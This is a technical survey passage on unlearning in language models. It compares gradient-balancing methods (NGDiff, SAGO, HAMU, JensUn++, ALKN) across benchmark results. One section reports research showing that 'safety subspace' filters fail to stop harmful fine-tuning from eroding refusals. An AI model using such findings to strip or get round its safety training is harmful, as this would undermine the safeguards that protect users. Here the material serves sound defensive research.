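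Null-space methods confine updates to directions with small singular values, which are directions the retained inputs use little. This is not the reverse of Bai and colleagues' approach, because their singular values measure how strongly the objectives together push along a direction.

When the method is extended to many targets, one refusal target may push a component up while another pushes it down. The sum is then weak, and the method discards the component. This avoids damage from a step on which the targets conflict, but neither target makes progress in a direction that matters for both. Bai and colleagues tested one forget set at a time, so they didn't encounter this case.

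### Is there a subspace only for safety?

Some defences make stronger assumptions than the methods described so far. They define a "safety subspace" as the leading directions of the weight change that made a model safe, then use it to filter later fine-tuning. If this works, a customer can train the model on new data, and a projection will remove the parts of the update that would undo the refusals.

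Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They built candidate subspaces from two weight changes, one from the base model to its publicly released aligned version and one from the base model to a version they fine-tuned only on safe answers. For comparison, they used random selections of the same singular vectors and subspaces from random matrices.

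They then fine-tuned the safe models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update inside a candidate subspace. The share of each update that lay in the leading directions was no larger for harmful training than for useful training. These directions influenced behaviour more than random ones did, but they made the mathematics training more effective as well as the harmful training more harmful.

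A more realistic test mixed the two kinds of data, with harmful examples making up 20% of the training set. The table shows how keeping only half of the directions affected three Qwen models. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, followed by a harmfulness score from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Leading half | Random half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 55%, 1.80 | 53%, 1.63 | 60%, 2.16 |
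| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.62 | 73%, 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.60 | 76%, 1.46 | 81%, 1.96 |

Keeping the leading half of the directions left all three models more harmful than keeping a random half did, with little or no advantage in mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing the leading directions instead. Harmfulness and usefulness both fell as they removed more. Usefulness fell faster than it did with random removal, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so the supposed safety subspace was a worse filter than a random one.

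Perhaps a safety subspace exists somewhere else. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the leading directions of different updates overlap. For two subspaces with perpendicular axes $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ and dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, these two updates should overlap most. Instead, harmful updates overlapped most with useful ones. For the models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the useful update and the safety update. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, which suggests that the updates share a set of influential directions for learning in general. Analysing individual layers, or using a different method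 of safety training, led to the same conclusion.

The last experiment compared activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with activations on the mathematics prompts.

These results are strong evidence against filtering updates with a subspace taken from alignment. They also matter for merging many refusal targets, because the leading axes of a joint subspace built from the weight changes in refusal training will probably include directions that the model needs for learning anything.

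Ponkshe and colleagues infer from the activation experiment that safety isn't linearly separable, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion because their overlap measure compares only the directions in which activations are largest. Suppose harmless and harmful prompts both produce activations spread widely over the same plane, with harmless ones 1 unit above it and harmful ones 1 unit below. The two leading axes are the same for both kinds of prompt, so the overlap is 1, yet the plane separates them perfectly. A refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, could therefore exist in these models without showing up in the test.

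Null-space protection requires a sample of the inputs whose outputs should stay the same, and enough of the safety gradient outside the directions those inputs use. It doesn't require a subspace used only for safety. Niu and colleagues found that enough of the gradient lay outside those directions in a Qwen2.5 model the same size as the largest one in the table. The protection may still remove much of the safety gradient, because the engineer has to discard the part that lies along the shared directions Ponkshe and colleagues identified.

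## Forgetting against retention in language models

Null-space methods keep an update out of the directions that retained inputs use. Most methods for removing knowledge from language models instead train on two losses at once, one for forgetting and one for retention, and try to manage the trade-off between them.

### Two losses with opposite aims

Gradient ascent on the forget set, the simplest removal method, tends to severely damage the model when used alone. In an experiment on removing biosecurity knowledge in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, it cut a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 59.8% to 24.7%, about the score from guessing. To limit this damage, *gradient difference* (GDiff), a 2022 method, adds ordinary training on a retain set.

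Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, treat this as a weighted sum of two tasks:

$$c\,L_r + (1-c)\,L_f .$$

Here $L_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $L_f$ is a forget loss that falls as the model forgets. For gradient ascent, $L_f$ is minus the ordinary loss on the forget text. Setting $c = 1$ gives fine-tuning on retained data only, $c = 0$ gives pure gradient ascent, and GDiff uses $c = 0.5$. Both losses should fall, so a negative dot product between their gradients, $g_r$ and $g_f$, again means conflict.

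A model that minimises this weighted sum is Pareto optimal because the weights are positive. Bu and colleagues point out that this guarantees little, because a model that perfectly remembers both sets is Pareto optimal too. With gradient ascent, the sum may have no minimum, because a model can keep lowering $L_f$ forever by making the forget text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a widely used alternative, avoids this with a forget loss that levels off once the text is much less likely than it was under the original model.

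### Giving both tasks an equal share

Bu and colleagues' method, NGDiff, scales both gradients to length 1 so that the longer one doesn't dominate the sum:

$$d = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} + \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|} .$$

NGDiff stands for "normalized gradient difference", because the paper writes the forget gradient with the opposite sign. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients, then $g_r \cdot d = \|g_r\|(1 + \cos\varphi)$ and $g_f \cdot d = \|g_f\|(1 + \cos\varphi)$. A small enough step therefore lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Every ten steps, NGDiff chooses the step size by measuring the retain loss at three points along the update, fitting a parabola and aiming for its lowest point.

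Bu and colleagues tested NGDiff on TOFU, using five models released in 2023 or earlier. The models had to forget 20 of the benchmark's 200 fictitious authors. Each cell below gives the share of answers the model still reproduced, first for those it had to forget and then for those it had to retain. LossNorm divides each loss by its own size.

| Model | GDiff, $c=0.9$ | GDiff, $c=0.5$ | NPO | LossNorm | NGDiff |
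|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 81%, 99% | 3%, 31% | 0%, 0% | 43%, 75% | 2%, 75% |
| Falcon-1B | 4%, 43% | 0%, 31% | 2%, 11% | 6%, 52% | 2%, 43% |
| GPT2-XL | 3%, 38% | 0%, 25% | 3%, 14% | 2%, 38% | 5%, 79% |
| Llama-2-7B | 81%, 85% | 1%, 32% | 71%, 68% | 1%, 26% | 0%, 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 100% | 95%, 94% | 39%, 34% | 26%, 93% | 1%, 100% |

Only NGDiff forgot nearly everything on all five models while keeping at least half of the answers they were meant to retain on at least four of them. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the other methods used fixed step sizes. With a fixed step size, NGDiff kept 61% of these answers on Phi-1.5 instead of 75%, still about twice as many as GDiff with equal weights.

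The weighted sum also received little tuning. Llama-2-7B forgot little with $c = 0.9$, but with $c = 0.5$ it lost two thirds of the answers it was meant to retain. A good weight may lie between these values. The tests on Phi-1.5 also included $c = 0.7$, with which the model forgot the authors but retained less than it did with NGDiff.

A second benchmark, MUSE-News, tests separately whether a model can recite news articles and whether it knows what they say. NGDiff cut Llama-2-7B's recitation score from 0.56 to 0.04 but lowered its score on questions about the articles only from 0.76 to 0.46, so most of the knowledge was still accessible.

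Wu and Harandi, in *MUNBa* (2025), derive an update from Nash bargaining, with forgetting and retention as the two players. The general bargaining condition on the weights then becomes

$$\alpha_r^2\|g_r\|^2 + \alpha_r\alpha_f\, g_r \cdot g_f = 1, \qquad \alpha_f^2\|g_f\|^2 + \alpha_r\alpha_f\, g_r \cdot g_f = 1 .$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\alpha_r\|g_r\| = \alpha_f\|g_f\|$, and substituting this back gives

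$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\cos\varphi}}\left(\frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} + \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}\right).$$

So two-player bargaining gives the same update direction as NGDiff, and only the length differs. NGDiff's update shrinks as the gradients approach opposite directions, while MUNBa's always has length $\sqrt 2$. At a cosine of $-0.9$, MUNBa's update is 3.2 times as long as NGDiff's, which lets forgetting continue but increases the risk from curvature.

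Wu and Harandi's published formula for $\alpha_f$ doesn't match their equations. It is too small by a factor of $\sin^2\varphi$, and code that used it as printed would raise the forget loss whenever $\cos\varphi$ was below about $-0.62$.

The MUNBa experiments cover only image models. After MUNBa was used to make an image generator forget nudity, adversarial prompts brought it back 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.3% for SalUn. Image quality was also much better (an FID of 15.9 against 25.1). For language models, NGDiff's results are the best available evidence about MUNBa, because the two methods share an update direction.

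### Putting retention first

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* makes retention the main task and allows forgetting only where it does not harm retention. Its method, SAGO, compares the forget and retain gradients one parameter at a time. It uses the forget gradient's entry where the two have the same sign and the retain gradient's entry where the signs differ.

Suppose $g_r = (2, 1)$ and $g_f = (1, -3)$. The signs agree on the first parameter and differ on the second, so SAGO's update is $(1, 1)$. Its dot product with the retain gradient is 3, but its dot product with the forget gradient is $-2$, so the step works against forgetting. SAGO protects retention on every small step but doesn't guarantee any forgetting. NGDiff's update, about $(1.21, -0.50)$, would improve both in this example.

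The paper also claims to prove that SAGO's update follows the retain gradient more closely than PCGrad's when both losses have equal weight. This can't be true in general. Suppose the retain gradient is $g_r = (10, 1)$ and the forget gradient is $g_f = (1, 10)$. The signs agree in both coordinates, so SAGO uses the forget gradient alone, which has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the retain gradient. The gradients don't conflict, so PCGrad adds them, and the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the retain gradient.

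The experiments tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. They also tested removing knowledge of 50 famous people at once from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the RWKU benchmark. RWKU scores measure overlap with the correct answers, out of 100. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and RMU is the removal method published with WMDP.

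| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU after biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU after cyber | RWKU, forgotten people | RWKU, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| RMU | 28.0 | 50.1 | 27.7 | 57.8 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| … with PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| … with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
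| SimNPO + retain loss | 26.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 51.4 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| … with PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 31.1 | 57.9 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| … with SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

On WMDP, most of the improvement came from handling the gradient conflict at all, and SAGO scored about one point higher than PCGrad. Its advantage was larger on RWKU, but even the best version lost a third of the knowledge about people that the model was meant to retain. The plain sums are also weak baselines, because the researchers adjusted the loss weights to match the amount of forgetting across methods rather than to find the plain sum's best trade-off. The plain sum's MMLU score of near 25% suggests that its weights were badly wrong for biology.

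The paper also measured gradient conflict during 100 steps of training on the cyber task. The average cosine between the forget and retain gradients was $-0.40$ with the plain sum and $-0.35$ with SAGO. SAGO's update had an average cosine of 0.57 with the retain gradient and 0.17 with the forget gradient. When the two gradients have a cosine of $-0.35$, NGDiff's direction has a cosine of 0.57 with each. SAGO therefore achieved much less forgetting per step than NGDiff would, without aligning any better with the retain gradient. SAGO's filter might still help in other ways, such as by removing sampling noise, but the paper didn't compare the two methods.

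### The minimum price of forgetting

Chen and colleagues derived their threshold for unavoidable damage from a formula for the smallest possible change in the retain loss. Let $s$ be the cosine between the gradients of the ordinary losses on the forget and retain sets. This is $-\cos\varphi$ for gradient ascent, so a higher $s$ means more conflict. Let $R$ be the longest permitted step, and let $q$ be the required amount of forgetting, as a share of the most that a step of that length can achieve. For $s > -q$, the retain loss changes by at least

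$$R\,\|g_r\|\left(s\,q - \sqrt{1-s^2}\,\sqrt{1-q^2}\right).$$

The first term is the effect on the retain loss of the part of the step needed for forgetting. The second term is the gain from using the remaining length, $R\sqrt{1-q^2}$, to lower the retain loss as much as possible without affecting the forget loss. If $s \le -q$, the best step for retention also forgets enough, so the developer can take that step.

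The table gives the smallest change in the retain loss as a share of the largest fall that a step of the same length could achieve. Negative numbers mean that retention can still improve.

| Similarity $s$ | 30% of maximum forgetting | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.95 | −0.80 | −0.44 |
| 0.4 | −0.75 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.46 |
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.90 |

For fixed gradient lengths, the dot product alone determines how much the retain loss must rise for a given amount of forgetting. At the level of conflict in the cyber experiment, $s = 0.4$, a step can achieve 90% of the maximum forgetting without raising the retain loss. A conflict of that size doesn't by itself force a model to lose ability, so when ability does fall, the cause may be the choice of weights, curvature or a poor retain set.

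Chen and colleagues turned the formula into an algorithm, HAMU. Among the steps that forget the required amount, it takes the one that leaves the retain loss lowest, and it can stop when every such step would raise that loss. They tested the theory on an image classifier by changing the forget set from pictures of a single class to a random mixture of all classes. The dot product rose almost in proportion to the share of mixed pictures, and improving both losses became harder with every method. The dot product also rose during training, as the easy improvements ran out.

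In a test on Llama-2-7B, the dot product was about 50% higher when the retain set included paraphrases of the forget data. Only GDiff and the version of HAMU that fixes the amount of forgetting improved both losses. A second version of HAMU, meant to guarantee retention, fell slightly short until Chen and colleagues reduced the learning rate, because the formula holds only for small steps. All the methods used the same learning rate, so some baselines may have done worse than they could have.

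Developers can also try to change the dot product instead of accepting it. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, evaluate the forget loss after an imagined retention step of size $\alpha$:

$$L_r(\theta) + L_f(\theta - \alpha g_r) \;\approx\; L_r(\theta) + L_f(\theta) - \alpha\, g_r \cdot g_f .$$

Minimising this pushes the model towards parameters where the two gradients agree. On CIFAR-10 images, the method's average gap from a retrained model was smaller than SalUn's when the model had to forget 10% of the data (0.89 percentage points against 2.15), but larger when it had to forget 50% (2.62 against 2.18).

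The training data also affect how much the objectives conflict. When Zhong and colleagues rewrote all their training text as questions and answers, the gradients of their three objectives went from nearly independent to strongly aligned. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues more generally that choosing better forget and retain data can improve the whole set of available trade-offs.

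### Stationary without having forgotten

With two losses, a model is Pareto stationary when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one is zero. A model that fits its retained data perfectly has a retention gradient of $g_r = 0$, so it is stationary before unlearning begins. Pareto stationarity is therefore not evidence that a model has forgotten anything.

Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, try to reduce the conflict between forgetting and retention by changing the forget loss. They train the model to respond to forgotten examples as it would to unfamiliar ones, for instance by giving every possible label the same probability. Forgetting is complete when this loss reaches its minimum of zero.

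They then compared a weighted sum with UPGrad, which projects each gradient so that it conflicts with none of the others, then averages the results. When an image classifier had to forget 10% of CIFAR-10, the best older method had an average gap of 6.1 points from a retrained model. The new loss reduced this to 2.7 with a weighted sum and 2.2 with UPGrad, so the choice of loss mattered more than the gradient algorithm. When the classifier had to forget 50%, UPGrad made more difference with the equal-probability loss, reducing the gap from 10.7 to 6.8. They left language models to future work.

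### What a pooled forget gradient hides

NGDiff, MUNBa, SAGO and HAMU each use a single forget gradient, which is an average over all the targets if the forget set contains several. The 20 fictitious authors in Bu and colleagues' experiment shared one forget loss, and so did the 50 famous people in the SAGO experiment.

Suppose that two targets have the forget gradients

$$g_A = (11, 1), \qquad g_B = (-9, 1),$$

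and that the retain gradient is $(1, 1)$. The cosine between the two forget gradients is $-0.98$, so they nearly cancel. Their average is $(1, 1)$, the same as the retain gradient. The forget–retain pair appears to be in perfect agreement, and all four methods step in the same direction. With a step of $-0.01 \times (1, 1)$, the losses change as follows:

| Loss | Change |
|---|---|
| Retain | −0.02 |
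| Average forget | −0.02 |
| Target A | −0.12 |
| Target B | +0.08 |

Both numbers the methods monitor improve while the model gets better at recalling target B. A step of $-0.01 \times (0, 1)$ would have lowered every loss by 0.01, so the failure was avoidable. The methods couldn't find that step because averaging had discarded the information they needed.

With more targets, a single failure is even easier to miss. If one person's forget loss rises by 1 while the losses for 49 others each fall by 0.05, the average still falls. Averages can also hide the failure in the final evaluation, since a model with a low mean score on RWKU may still answer questions about a few of the 50 people accurately.

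Pooling can cause problems even when the gradients do not oppose each other. In gradient ascent, the push on a word's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. This factor is 0.01 for a word the model still predicts with 99% probability and 0.99 for a word it now predicts with 1% probability. Knowledge the model has already lost can therefore dominate the pooled gradient.

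Wu and Harandi's experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, hints that several targets are harder to remove together than one alone. Removing one breed of pet cut the model's accuracy on that breed from 52% to 2.5%, but removing three breeds together cut accuracy on them only from 73% to 32.5%. All the rival methods also left more knowledge behind with three breeds. Conflict between the breeds is one possible reason, but Wu and Harandi didn't measure it, and the three breeds were easier for the original model to recognise.

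### Attempts to split the forget set

Some researchers divide the forget set, but usually not by target. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) divides it by token (a word or word fragment). Some tokens carry the unwanted knowledge, while others are ordinary language the model needs elsewhere. The paper defines a token's conflict by how far the model must move from its best performance on retained data to suppress that token. Computing this exactly would require a separate optimisation for every token, so the method learns the tokens' importance during training.

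*BalDRO* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the forget set by difficulty. Under NPO, the model forgot examples with similar starting points at very different speeds, the same problem that BEND addresses for memorised images. One version of the method trains on the hardest half of each batch. The other gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\beta}$, where $\ell$ is its forget loss and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, an example with a loss of 2 gets 88% of the weight when paired with one whose loss is 0. On TOFU, both versions improved NPO's forgetting score by more than 20%, with slightly better retention.

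This kind of weighting could help in the two-target example, where a weight of 45% on A and 55% on B gives the direction $(0, 1)$, which improves both. But BalDRO responds to the size of the losses and doesn't detect that the gradients oppose each other, so it shifts weight to B only after B has fallen behind.

*GRAIL* (2025) comes closer to separating targets in a language model. It treats private information and copyrighted text as two domains and looks for parameters that matter to both. When the researchers simply combined the domains on Llama-2-7B, the results for copyright stayed high, but the model lost much more of the private-domain knowledge it was supposed to keep. An average over the two domains would have partly hidden this loss. But the experiment has only two broad domains, and each may contain many conflicting requests.

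Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUPareto*, also give every removal request its own gradient, though they work with image classifiers rather than language models. They study *federated learning*, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data, and up to five of 20 clients ask for removal at once. They report that the gradients of the clients asking for removal often conflict with one another and with those of the remaining clients. Their method applies MGDA to all the gradients and accepts a step only if it passes a test on each client's loss. When no step passes, the method projects the forget gradients away from the remaining clients' gradients and continues forgetting, at some risk to retention.

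Checking each target's loss separately requires only a forward pass per target, with no extra gradients. In the two-target example, this check would show that B's loss had risen.

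## Many removal requests in one language model

A language model may do worse with 200 removal targets than with 50 because the targets conflict, so that removing one brings back another. Each removal may also slightly reduce the model's general ability, and these losses can add up even when the targets are unrelated. The extra targets may also be harder to remove, or add more training text. The cause matters to a developer because an algorithm that reconciles conflicting gradients won't make a hard target easier to remove.

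### From 50 facts to 200

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, removed 50, 100 and 200 facts about the Harry Potter novels from Qwen3.5-27B. They wanted to stop the model from inferring the facts as well as recalling them. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

The DUMIC method searches for such chains of supporting facts by prompting the model with questions and by decoding names from its activations. It then chooses a set of facts that breaks every chain it found, preferring facts for which the model's confidence is lower. An ordinary unlearning method then trains the model to forget the targets and the chosen facts together.

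A chain's score depends on the model's confidence in the fact it is least sure of. If that confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the chain scores $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. If the model answers wrongly about any fact in the chain, the chain scores 1. The final score averages over each target's chains and then over all targets.

| Targets | Average of five methods | Gradient ascent | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
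| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that less complete coverage of the supporting chains explains part of the decline. They added the facts in order of how many supporting chains each had. The search may have found a smaller share of the chains for the later facts, leaving the model more ways to infer them. Missing one chain can also lower the score more when a target has few chains, by half for a target with two but by only 2% for a target with 50.

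If the first 100 facts scored the same in the 200-fact run as before, the other 100 must have averaged 0.54 across the five methods, which is plausible for harder targets. For SimNPO, though, the added facts would have had to average 0.07. That seems too low, because SimNPO scored 0.81 on the first 100 facts even when it trained without any supporting facts. So SimNPO probably also became worse at removing the original facts, which thin coverage of the new ones can't explain.

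Conflict between targets is one possible reason, and the choice of checkpoint is another. Wang and colleagues trained for five epochs (passes over the data) and kept the checkpoint from the last epoch in which the model scored above 0.8 on a set of retained questions. If 200 targets reduced general ability sooner, this rule would have selected a model with less training, and the accumulated damage would look like weak forgetting. Scoring the original 50 facts separately in every run would show whether results on them got worse, and using the same number of epochs would rule out the effect of the checkpoint.

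A larger forget set can ruin a model even when the number of targets stays the same. Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 100 facts from Gemma4-31B-Base, with three different forget sets. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model still answered as it originally did.

| Forget set | Forgetting score | Nearby facts | Reasoning benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
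| None (original model) | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Targets only | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
| Targets and chosen supporting facts | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

The perfect forgetting score in the last row comes from a broken model. The same procedure did much less damage to Qwen, which kept 71% of its answers about nearby facts.

Related targets can also reinforce each other, because removing one fact about a family evidently weakens others. On Qwen, training on the 100 targets alone gave scores of about 0.8 with four of the five methods, even though the score measures only the supporting chains.

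### Four topics together or one after another

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* compares joint and sequential removal on a benchmark called SUITE, which has 25 facts on each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

In this strict test, the researchers wrote 15 variants of every question and counted a fact as forgotten only if none of them revealed it. Direct questions name the topic and ask for a fact, reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic, and indirect questions leave out the topic's name, for example by asking how many seconds into its flight the disaster of January 1986 happened. The training data contained no indirect questions.

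The retained questions show where forgetting should stop. Some are about the same shuttle before the disaster, and others are about more distant subjects, such as other space missions. Some copy the wording of a forget question but ask about Usain Bolt's sprint times, and some use the word "Challenger" for an ocean trench.

The researchers tested three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the share of the 100 facts that each model still revealed, first after sequential removal and then after joint removal. The last column gives the range of gibberish answers to forget questions across all six runs. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea".

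| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3-3B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 88% | 89% | under 1% |
| GDiff | 38% → 38% | 6% → 36% | 61% → 53% | 16–94% |
| NPO | 29% → 35% | 36% → 62% | 5% → 43% | 9–30% |
| PDU | 33% → 62% | 15% → 64% | 3% → 38% | 9–92% |
| JensUn | 14% → 8% | 4% → 20% | 2% → 4% | 73–92% |
| JensUn++ | 3% → 8% | 3% → 0% | 3% → 10% | 0–0.1% |

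Joint removal left more of the target facts in the model than sequential removal in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but it preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep in 13 of them. With NPO on Qwen, for example, sequential removal left 5% of the target facts and cut accuracy on retained questions from 52% to 30%, while joint removal left 43% and kept accuracy at 49%. The two procedures mostly ended at different points on the same trade-off, with the four separate runs of sequential removal erasing more target facts and more of the other knowledge.

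The researchers also tuned every method on the Challenger topic alone, and those settings may be too weak to remove four topics at once. So the weaker forgetting in joint removal is not good evidence that the topics conflict.

The averages don't show how widely results varied by topic. After sequential removal with NPO, Llama revealed 80% of the facts about Salem but only 4% of those about Steve Jobs. With GDiff, it revealed 76% of the facts about Salem and none of those about Challenger.

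One result suggests that later removals undid an earlier one. JensUn removed every Challenger fact from Llama when that was the only topic, but after three more topics the model revealed 24% of those facts. With GDiff, the rate fell from 4% to zero. The later topics' forget data may not have caused JensUn's increase, because each stage also trained on retained questions. Fine-tuning the jointly trained JensUn model on retained questions alone raised its rate from 8% to 18%, so ordinary training can bring facts back without any conflict between removal targets.

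### What JensUn++ changes

Models trained with JensUn often failed to produce the intended reply and repeated "NoNoNo". JensUn++ trains each model to refuse in a complete sentence similar to one it already uses for unanswerable questions. For Llama, the sentence is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

A model can learn to begin with a refusal and still be able to continue the original answer if given its first few tokens. JensUn++ starts the refusal immediately in half of the training examples. In the other half, it gives the model the first $i$ tokens of the original answer and trains it to refuse from there, choosing $i$ with probability proportional to $1/i$. Without these partial answers, Llama's training loss fell below one millionth, but the model still revealed 48% of the Challenger facts in the worst case. Adding the partial answers reduced that worst-case figure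 to zero.

JensUn++ also balances forgetting and retention by rescaling the forget loss:

$$\lambda_f\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + \epsilon}\,L_f + \lambda_r L_r .$$

Here $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ are fixed weights, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This rescaling resembles NGDiff, which gives both gradients equal length, but JensUn++ takes the gradients with respect to the model's output scores, so it needs no extra backward pass. Without the rescaling, removing the Challenger facts required a learning rate about 13 times as high. Fine-tuning on retained questions then brought back 44% of the facts, compared with 16% for the full method.

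The last change pairs each forget question with a retained question of the same form, so that the model can't base its refusals on the form. Pairing also helped the other methods. With pairing, PDU left 36% of the Challenger facts, compared with 72% without it.

JensUn++ teaches models to refuse, so some of the knowledge may remain. After joint removal, fine-tuning on retained questions raised the share of forgotten facts that Ministral revealed from 0% to 23%. The share rose only from 8% to 11% in Llama and from 10% to 12% in Qwen. The method also makes models refuse questions they should still answer on topics close to the forgotten ones. For example, after sequential removal, Llama refused to say what covered the nose cap of the Challenger orbiter. Ministral's accuracy on such questions fell from 39% to 23% after joint removal.

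None of these changes treats the four topics separately. In joint removal, JensUn++ pools them into a single forget loss, and afterwards no model's answers to SUITE's questions contained more than 10% of the facts. Four unrelated topics evidently don't conflict enough to make a pooled loss fail, at least when the training data is well chosen.

### Why a later removal can overshoot

Sequential requests often resemble one another. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* that this similarity makes later removals more harmful. An earlier removal partly erases the next target, so if the developer then applies the usual procedure at full strength, the model forgets too much and loses general ability. They call this *cascading degradation* to distinguish it from damage that simply adds up.

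A small classifier shows the mechanism. Suppose it gives an example $x$ the correct label with probability $p = \sigma(x \cdot \theta)$, where $\theta$ contains the parameters and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. One step of gradient ascent changes the parameters by

$$-\eta\,(1-p)\,x .$$

If the score $x \cdot \theta$ is 2, then $p = 0.88$ and the factor $1-p$ is 0.12. If removing a related example has already lowered the score to 0, the factor is 0.5, so the step is about four times as large even though there is less left to forget.

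Wuerkaixi and colleagues generalise this to two datasets of $n$ examples each. Every example in the second dataset has a partner in the first with the same label. Its dot product with that partner is positive, and its dot products with the other examples in the first dataset are small by comparison. Let the rows of $X$ be the examples in the second dataset. Let $\Delta\theta_{\text{after}}$ be the parameter change from removing that dataset after the first one, and $\Delta\theta_{\text{alone}}$ the change from removing it from the original model. Their proposition states that after $T$ steps of gradient ascent,

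$$\|X\,\Delta\theta_{\text{after}}\| \;>\; \|X\,\Delta\theta_{\text{alone}}\| + T\,C\sqrt{n}$$

for some positive constant $C$. The quantity on each side is the change in the model's scores on the second dataset, so the proposition measures parameter movement by its effect on those examples.

The direction of the result is right, but the extra movement can't keep growing with the number of steps $T$. The factor $1-p$ never exceeds 1, so the parameters move at the same speed in both cases once the model has nearly forgotten the data in each, and no single $C$ can work for every $T$.

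The gradients of the two targets in this proposition have a positive dot product, so a step that removes one also helps remove the other. Cascading degradation is therefore not gradient conflict, and projecting one gradient away from the other would not address its cause. The developer instead needs to apply weaker removal updates to targets that the model has already partly forgotten.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested the idea on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. They made a model forget five groups of four authors, one group after another, using NPO with a retain loss. The probability the model gave to each later group's answers had already dropped substantially before it was trained to forget that group. They also removed each group from a fresh copy of the original model, until the copy had forgotten about as much of the group as the model in the sequence had. Removing a group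 this way reduced general ability less than removing it in the sequence did, and the difference grew with later groups.

The next table shows Phi-1.5's general-ability score after each removal. Wuerkaixi and colleagues built their method, ALKN, on the *task vectors* method.

| Method | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO + retain loss | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
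| Task vectors | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ALKN | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

With NPO, the fifth removal lowered the score three times as much as the first. This may be because all five groups contained the same kind of author biography, or because a damaged model is more fragile, whatever is removed next. Testing a sequence of unrelated topics would help separate these explanations.

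The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget data, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. Fine-tuning changes the model most on words to which it assigns low probability, so half-forgotten text produces a large change to subtract. ALKN multiplies the loss for each word by $\sigma(s(p-1))$, where $p$ is the word's probability before the removal and $s$ is a constant. With $s = 4$, this multiplier is 0.5 for a word with a probability of 1 and only 0.12 for a word with a probability of 0.5.

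ALKN also steers each removal towards parameters that earlier removals did not change much, and uses a lower learning rate for parameters that those removals changed a lot. This per-target formulation gives each request its own set of parameters as far as possible.

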